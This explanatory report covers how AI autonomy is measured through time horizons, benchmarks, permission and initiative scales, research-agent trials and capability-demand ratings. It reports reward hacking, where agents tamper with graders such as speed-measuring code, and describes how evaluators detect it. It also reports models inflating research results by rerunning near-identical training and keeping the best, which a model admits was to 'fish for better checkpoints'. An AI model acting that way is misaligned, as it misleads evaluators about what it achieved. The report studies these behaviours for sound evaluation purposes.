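MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines of code, and the model can work alone for weeks. In early July 2026, the best model scored 56 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model does not have to decide what to build, so MirrorCode tests sustained execution more than judgement. Knowledge may also help if a model remembers parts of a well-known program's code from training.

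Terminal-Bench uses smaller tasks, which the agent carries out by typing commands into a text-only terminal. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of 66 tasks, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail with automatic tests, and reports the average pass rate. A model that always passes the same half of the tasks therefore gets the same score as one that passes every task half the time, although the first is more dependable for anyone who knows which tasks it can do. The score also does not show how success changes with task length, as a time horizon does. Artificial Analysis has moved two earlier editions, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard, to its list of legacy tests.

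The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers have completed for pay, and people judge whether a client would accept the model's version, so it can cover work that an automatic test cannot mark. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with a US government database of occupations. Nine projects from the Remote Labor Index covered 22 per cent of the database's broad job categories, while 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, covered 13 per cent. Terminal-Bench covered 39 per cent with 232 tasks.

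Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also propose an autonomy scale that rates tasks by complexity instead of by how long they take a human. They define an agent's autonomy by how well it performs as complexity increases. This could allow comparisons across benchmarks that have no human timings.

### Few and uncertain human timings

METR's scale depends on how long people take to complete its tasks, but only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the tasks longer than a minute or so. METR averages only the successful times, so a task can look shorter than it is if slower people tend to give up.

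*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the growth rate.

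Familiarity with the work makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than the staff who maintained it did. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer with little background.

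Collecting more timings takes a lot of work, especially for longer tasks, which helps explain why METR relied so heavily on estimates for its new set. A commenter in the online discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that even the incomplete timings for METR's longer tasks took several researcher-years.

### Harnesses and token budgets

METR tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness, and fixes problems that make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It then runs the real test on a separate set of tasks. This gives each model a fair chance, but two models may end up with different harnesses.

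The choice among good harnesses may not matter much. According to another comment in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tried Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no significant difference from its own harnesses. The large gap between harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this, because one of them discarded the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

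METR also limits the tokens and time a model can use in each run. If a limit is too low, a model that was making progress gets the same score as one that was stuck. METR checks for this, but the problem grows with task length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that runs of Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business, can exceed 20 million tokens even though the individual decisions are simple. Comparing two horizons fairly therefore requires similar limits, or at least a statement of what the limits were.

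### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, but most jobs are messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, though their performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR later found that scores drop substantially when they reflect the overall quality of the work and not just the result of an automatic test.

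The November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

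Models show a similar weakness on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its general capabilities index.

The investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their companies. Faisal reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

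The direction of this gap fits the other evidence, but its size is less certain. Naam compared the workplace results with METR horizons that he estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, not with measured ones. An 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, for example because the instructions omit something essential. If 15 per cent of a company's tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 per cent of all tasks. For the model with a four-hour horizon and β = 0.6, this reduces the 80 per cent horizon from 48 minutes to about 10.

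The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88 per cent digital, but only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples involve it. METR has found that time horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but differ greatly in length, so a model's result in programming does not show how long a task it could finish in law or management.

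### Gaming the grader

An agent can pass an automatically marked test without doing the work. In the trading program task, for example, an agent might tamper with the code that measures speed instead of making the program faster. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalises the scores for those runs.

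Even a little cheating can lengthen the measured horizon. If cheating raised a model's success rate on four-hour tasks from 50 to 60 per cent, and β stayed at 0.6, the horizon would rise from 4 hours to about 6.4. Counting every run with cheating as a failure could make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to finish the task honestly. Evaluators can report the horizon both ways to give a range for what the model could do without cheating.

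## Separating autonomy from competence, permission and initiative

A claim that AI systems are becoming more autonomous may mean that they are more competent at long tasks, which a time horizon measures. It may also mean that users give them more permission, or that they show more initiative and start tasks nobody gave them.

The coding agent Claude Code combines high competence with little permission. In late 2025 it could run on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but its default settings required the user to approve every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the reverse case, an agent that runs continuously in the background of an application without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator.

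### How much freedom the operator allows

Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean permission. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they sort agents into five levels by the user's role. Their running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's part changes:

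| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for advice and preferences. |
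| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important action. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can only read its activity log or switch it off. |

Since the same agent could work at any of these levels, Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. A developer could require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. The level also doesn't indicate how good the report will be. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate the risks of agents they build, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

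In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) accept the distinction but argue that operators must consider what an agent can do when setting its permission. When an agent has less supervision, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so the operator has to limit the damage it could cause. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries to an internal dashboard can safely work alone because it cannot change any official record. An agent that can change such records may still be acceptable if a person triggers every step.

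*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each system two ratings. The capability level, from C1 to C5, is what the system can do, and the allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, is what the company lets it do. An A1 agent performs a single task when someone calls it, and an A2 agent gives advice. An A3 agent carries out several steps under supervision, and an A4 agent pursues a goal without approval for each step. An A5 agent makes operating decisions under policies that people set in advance.

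An agent's capability level limits the permission it can get. Advanced coding agents are at C4, for example, so they can operate at A4 at most. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable or the agent needs a lower level. That decision depends largely on whether people can undo the agent's mistakes. They can easily reverse a coding agent's change to a program, but not a command to an industrial chemical process, so two equally capable agents may get different permissions.

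This ceiling is hard to reconcile with the claim that permission is independent of capability. The calculator agent would probably rate C1, which would limit it to A1, where a person has to start every task. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of ceilings does not allow for this. Their capability scale also mixes reasoning with autonomy. Moving from C1 to C2 requires better reasoning, C3 adds planning and the use of tools, and C5 adds monitoring and adaptation. A low rating could therefore mean either that an agent reasons badly or that it reasons well but cannot sustain a long task.

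### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from real use on permission. It measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat.

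The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than they get. The smooth trend supports this, although users may also have been attempting longer tasks and the product was improving. The gap between these times and the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is much weaker evidence, because an agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person five hours in 30 minutes. Anthropic also cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable.

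Experience changed how people supervised the agent in a way that a single permission level would not capture. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users checked fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often once work was under way, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

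On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so 35 per cent of the time to offer the user a choice between approaches. In an autonomy test with nobody to answer, a model that stops to ask a sensible question could score lower than one that guesses.

### Acting without a request

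Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to measure initiative. The scale has seven dimensions, including goal formation, social agency and temporal persistence (keeping memory and identity across sessions). Each runs from 0, for a system that is inert without direct input, to 5, for one that sets and revises its own goals. On each dimension, a system gets an active score for when it is working or talking with a user and an ambient score for when it is idle.

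Scheduled activity, such as sending a digest every morning, earns an ambient score of 2. Adapting to an outside event, such as a new file arriving, earns a 3. To earn a 4, the system has to pass the Idle-Gap Test by doing something that arises from its own internal state when there is no user prompt, scheduled trigger or outside event. These are the average scores for the six systems that Presgraves assessed:

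| System | Type | Active | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | Companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | Assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | Assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The three task agents have similar active scores, but their ambient scores are lower and come entirely from scheduled work. Presgraves points out that a model with a long time horizon may still do nothing unless someone gives it a task, so the horizon cannot be used as a measure of initiative.

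Only Airi passed the Idle-Gap Test. Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater, a conflict of interest he discloses. He scored Airi after about eleven months of use and the other systems mainly from public documents. The ranking is therefore weak evidence until other people repeat the assessment.

The scale may also measure the harness more than the model. A timer does not disqualify a system if it only wakes the system up and the system's internal state determines what happens next. A developer might therefore raise Claude Code's ambient score, without changing the model, by waking it every hour with its saved notes and letting it decide what to do.

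A higher score isn't always better either. An assistant that never mentions that its user's insurance has expired shows too little initiative, but one that buys a new policy without asking shows too much. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and model them differently from capabilities. More of a capability should never make success less likely, but a propensity has to fall within a range that suits the task. In simplified form:

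P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the suitable range, and a controls how sharply success falls near those limits. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and A scales the result so its peak is 1. If u is infinite, the last term becomes 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary capability curve.

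In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last, so only a moderate attitude to risk leads to the best choice. The researchers did not test initiative, but they tested a related tendency to answer or act when unsure. They predicted models' performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

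### What remains after knowledge and reasoning

An evaluator can largely set permission and initiative aside by giving every model the same task and the same freedom to act. Separating the ability to finish long tasks from knowledge and reasoning is harder.

One approach is to pose the same problem both as separate questions and as an open project. Suppose a project depends on ten decisions, and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time when the evaluator asks about it separately and supplies the necessary background. If errors are independent and any error ruins the project, the model should finish about 60 per cent of such projects:

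0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the model finishes only 36 per cent of the projects, its success rate is 0.6 times the 60 per cent predicted from its answers to the separate questions. Difficulty with remembering earlier results, following the plan or continuing to the end could explain the shortfall. If it finishes more than 60 per cent, it is probably repairing some of its errors. The comparison isn't perfect, because each separate question makes it clear that there is a decision to make. In a project, the model has to recognise this without being prompted, which may take reasoning as well as autonomy.

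Evaluators can also run the project with and without a supplied plan. If the plan helps a lot, the model was probably having trouble working out what to do, although a detailed plan also makes it easier to keep track of progress. Failures that remain with the plan are more likely to come from carrying out the work.

Reminding an agent to keep going interferes less with the measurement than helping it with the task. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed amount of time to improve small language models through further training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Because such prompts supply no facts or inferences about the task, comparing scores with and without them would come close to isolating persistence.

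Feng and colleagues propose a more general test called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person or another AI system gives it more help in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. This measures competence, although they present it as a test of how much autonomy developers have designed into an agent. An agent that passes alone would rate L5 even if its developers planned to require approval for every action. The test would separate the three capabilities better if the helper supplied only missing facts in one round, only missing inferences in another, and only reminders in a third.

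People can also help throughout a task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6. The fixed task makes the comparison fair, but a participant can make up for a model's poor judgement or lack of persistence. Comparing these results with runs by each model alone would show how much each model relies on that help.

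Epoch AI tests whether models learn over time when they are given much of the knowledge they need. The models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. They can take notes, and they know that only the last fifth of their games will count. Over 30 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve and stayed far below the expert score of 20 out of 21. Not knowing the rules cannot explain this, but the models may have reasoned badly about their mistakes or failed to use what they had learned. A test with separate questions about each game could help distinguish between these explanations.

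### Trying to rediscover a training method

AI research is a demanding test of autonomy because a project can fail at the idea, the experiments or the interpretation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people recently discovered. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

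On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slower training Sol's method caused and excluding improvements that came from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average even when the method has no effect. The models' transcripts show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). This behavior is therefore better described as a propensity to exaggerate than as a failure of knowledge or reasoning.

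A lack of endurance alone does not explain Fable 5's failure on InnovationEval, which required a new method, because the model did well on another long project. The AI company Prime Intellect had models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. None of the models in that test produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients similar to known ones.

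Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which is much like supplying a plan, but the model still fell short of the original result. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did not match the original result either. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Fable 5.1 may have given up on a working method because it lacked persistence, or because it failed to infer that its implementation was at fault.

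### Six days on an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had worked on those papers grade the results as conference submissions. The agents could not have memorised the findings, which were not public. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing time and web access. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one submission scored 2 and the other 1.

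The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. The researchers also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own. Lack of technical skill therefore explains little of the result.

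Some of the failures were clearly failures of autonomy, since none of them involved a missing fact or a difficult inference. Both agents used less than half of their model budget, although they could check it at any time and their papers weren't good enough according to their own reviews. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both exceeded the page limit they had been told to follow.

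One of the main scientific errors was probably not just a failure of reasoning, because a subagent that saw only the finished paper recognised it. The second paper sought a way to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables had changed in character. After a few signals inside the model failed to reveal the change, the agent concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this a huge leap. The subagent made the same objection, writing that failures of six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim.

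This resembles the comparison between a question and a project. The system could identify the faulty inference when reviewing a paper but did not avoid it when doing the research. Over fifteen rounds of review, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a different approach, though both could have.

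The comparison is weak evidence because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The subagent also listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, while the human experts knew which mattered most. This failure to prioritize shows a lack of research judgement, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how much evidence is enough. Poor judgement probably also explains why the agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

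Reasoning did not remove these problems. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, the same model reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote much worse, but failed in the same basic ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, also ran inadequate experiments and made no new contribution. It managed its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

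The sample is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The study's coauthors also disagree about what went wrong. Some blame poor judgement or a lack of creativity, others faulty logic, and others a tendency to stick with an early conclusion. To narrow this down, an evaluator could stop an agent when it abandons its exploration, show its evidence to a fresh copy of the same model, and ask whether five hours of small experiments justify the decision. If the copy answers yes, the model probably lacks judgement or reasons badly about evidence. If it answers no and explains why, the model can make the right judgement but fails to act on it during a long project.

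## Rating how much of each capability a task demands

Most test items require several capabilities at once. Many of the tests described so far deal with this by changing the items, for example by supplying facts or inventing names. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", keeps the items unchanged and rates how much of each capability they require. If a model fails a question that requires advanced chemistry but little logic, the likely cause is missing knowledge.

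In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every item from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o, answered the items. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in 2026, with a long supplement.

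### What the scales cover

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and does not know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; applied sciences, including medicine and law; formal sciences, such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
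| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality (unfamiliarity); volume (length) |

Logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning each have their own scale, and finding a rule from examples falls under learning and abstraction. In a classic test of modelling other minds, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

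The two extraneous scales rate features that make an item harder without requiring more knowledge or thought. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests. It matters because a model may have memorised a common item. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the item. A worksheet of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder than a single addition, but the arithmetic is no more advanced. A further measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

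For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues base the levels on every scale on how rare the ability is. An item's level is the smallest number l for which at least 95 per cent of random groups of 10^l people would include somebody who gets it right. (The paper has "highest" instead of "smallest", but any larger group would also pass.) If one person in 100 can solve an item, a group of 100 includes a solver only 63 per cent of the time, but a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the item is at level 3.

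Each step up the scale therefore means about a tenth as many people can solve the item. However, nobody tested groups of this size. A rubric for each scale describes the levels in words and gives three example items for each level, and the rater picks the level that fits. Whether level 4 in logic is as demanding as level 4 in history depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the rubrics.

### From ratings to an ability

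To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first select the items on which no other demand is higher. One item, about a 58-year-old man, has ratings of 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science and 3 for logic. It counts towards the model's ability in applied science only, because a failure on it would be weak evidence about the other two. The researchers then work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve:

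P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how steeply success falls as d rises. METR fits the same kind of curve to its results, but uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task instead of the demand level.

For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the selection for natural science knowledge leaves 3,785 items at levels 2 to 5. The model gets 62 per cent of them right. Its curve crosses 50 per cent at level 4.3, so its ability is 4.3, between undergraduate and graduate level. If a benchmark designer repeated each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40 per cent. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same and the fit gives a level no extra weight for having more than 100 items. The result also does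 not depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas in factor analysis it would.

Strictly, Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which equals ln(1 + exp(ka))/k. With k = 1 and a = 4.3, the area is 4.31, almost the same as the 50 per cent point. For a weak model with a = 0.5, the area is 0.97, nearly twice the 50 per cent point.

Estimates for the strongest models are less certain because these models often succeed even at level 5. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of items right at level 3 and 70 per cent at level 5. A curve through those two points would cross 50 per cent at about level 8, where there are no items. To constrain the curve, the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and they give this imaginary point half of the total weight. Ability estimates well above 5 therefore depend partly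 on that assumption.

### How reliable the ratings are

Five of the researchers checked the ratings on a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each item, and they settled large disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement with this index:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. The people averaged 0.83 before their discussion. GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their final ratings, with a low of 0.75 for applied science knowledge.

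These figures still allow sizeable errors. Two raters who always differed by one level would have a variance of 0.5, compared with about 2.9 for random ratings on six levels. Their agreement would be 0.83, even though one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can solve an item. Some errors were larger. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science, while the people gave it a 0, perhaps because they counted biology as a natural science.

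Using a language model to rate the items that language models take also risks circularity. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, reply that the rater only applies rubrics that encode the judgement of human experts. Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence in the *Nature* supplement, where they replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3. Its agreement with the human raters was 0.83, and its ratings predicted models' successes almost as well as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's own successes and failures were the easiest to predict with either rater, so their predictability was not just a result of GPT-4o rating its own test. Both models' ratings could still contain the same errors about what makes a question hard.

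### What reasoning benchmarks demand

The ratings show that benchmarks presented as reasoning tests often demand knowledge too. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team compared the scales that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with the scales that the ratings showed they measured. The team scored each benchmark by dividing the number of scales on both lists by the number on at least one. SciBench, a set of scientific problems, scored highest at 40 per cent, with two of five scales on both lists, and nine benchmarks scored zero.

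One of these nine was a set of civil service exam questions that its designers presented as a test of logical reasoning. The ADeLe Team lists it as measuring knowledge of the applied and social sciences instead. The questions may still require plenty of logic. To measure a capability, a benchmark also needs items that require different levels of it, so it can fail if nearly all its items require about the same amount.

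High scores can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. Developers' reports often cite MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as evidence of reasoning. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, most of these problems were at level 2 or 3 for reasoning, and the other main demand was mathematical knowledge. A high score is therefore evidence of intermediate reasoning and mathematical knowledge together.

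OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, has an easy half and a hard half. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 61.8 per cent on the easy half and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. Most of the easy problems were at level 3 for reasoning, with many at level 4, and most of the hard ones were at level 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model can reason, but only up to a level that the hard half exceeds. This is a better answer than using one score to declare that models can or cannot reason. But a shift of one level would explain the whole drop only if the curve were very steep, with k at about 2.4. Length, unfamiliarity and the need for critical thinking also rose a little in the hard half and may have contributed.

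The ratings cannot separate reasoning from knowledge when a task demands a lot of both, as the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad does. Its problems are at level 4 or 5 for logic and quantitative reasoning and for knowledge of the formal sciences. Zhou and colleagues attribute models' low scores to the reasoning demands, but the ratings alone are equally consistent with missing mathematical knowledge.

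### Items with several high demands

The same problem affects the ability estimates. The selection rule removes an item if another demand is higher, but keeps it if another demand is equal, so an item at level 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards a model's ability on both scales. This must happen often, because the selections for the five knowledge scales add up to more than 24,000 items, according to counts published by the ADeLe Team, while the whole set has only 16,108.

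Suppose a model has all the knowledge it needs at level 4 but gets level-4 logic right only half the time. If 60 per cent of the level-4 knowledge items also require level-4 logic, its success rate on the knowledge items will be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the fitted curve will understate its knowledge. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method depends on how the demands correlate in the chosen items.

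Most of those correlations are low or moderate. The main exception is learning and abstraction, which correlates strongly with logical reasoning and with the three scales for monitoring one's own thinking. Two of its correlations exceed 0.8. Low correlations among demands show that people can write items that need one capability without much of another, but models that are better at one may still tend to be better at the other.

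### Model size, distillation and step-by-step thinking

The ability profiles suggest that knowledge and reasoning improve for different reasons. Very large models had high ability on the knowledge scales, while small models and distilled models (small models trained on the output of a larger one) had lower ability. Models trained to think step by step were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, including a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters. They were also better at abstraction, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though the last result comes from only about 300 items.

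Overall accuracy does not show this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 74.8 per cent of all items right, compared with 68.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than twelve times as many parameters. The smaller model made up for weaker knowledge with stronger reasoning. Distillation seems to pass on reasoning better than knowledge, although small distilled models still did badly on spatial problems.

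Extra size also helped less as models grew. In both the Llama and the distilled families, abilities on nearly all the scales improved only slightly from the second-largest model to the largest. Yang and colleagues had likewise found that size raised the accuracy of immediate answers, which they treated as knowledge, much more than it raised the gain from thinking.

The result for size is easier to trust than the one for thinking because it holds within a family of similar models. Besides being trained differently, the thinking models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000 and may have run out of space on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues also did not test the Qwen models that the distilled models were built from. Comparing the two would show more directly what the training changed.

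### Predicting success on new items

If the scales capture what makes items hard, they should predict which new items a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make this prediction from the 18 ratings and the unguessability measure. They judged the program by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item the model got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

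The table compares this program with four alternatives. The figures are averages over the 15 models that give more weight to the more accurate ones:

| Basis for the prediction | New items, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
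| Average meaning of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model predicted success as well as the ratings did, but it took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the predictor that used the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings predicted success more accurately. They were also well calibrated, with predicted success rates that differed from the actual ones by about 4 percentage points on average.

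The last two rows weaken the case that the separate scales explain models' successes. Unfamiliarity, length and ease of guessing predict success fairly well without any rating of knowledge or reasoning. On unfamiliar benchmarks, GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of a question's difficulty scored within 0.05 of the full set of scales. The full set does add information, but much of what it predicts may be general difficulty.

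Predictions also got worse for the thinking models. The AUROC for o1, an early OpenAI model of this kind, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. This may be partly because the set contained few items hard enough to make o1 fail.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives the method's accuracy as about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to come from the method's AUROCs for those two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but AUROC is different from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are right. For o1, a program that always predicted success would have an accuracy of 84 per cent but an AUROC of 0.5.

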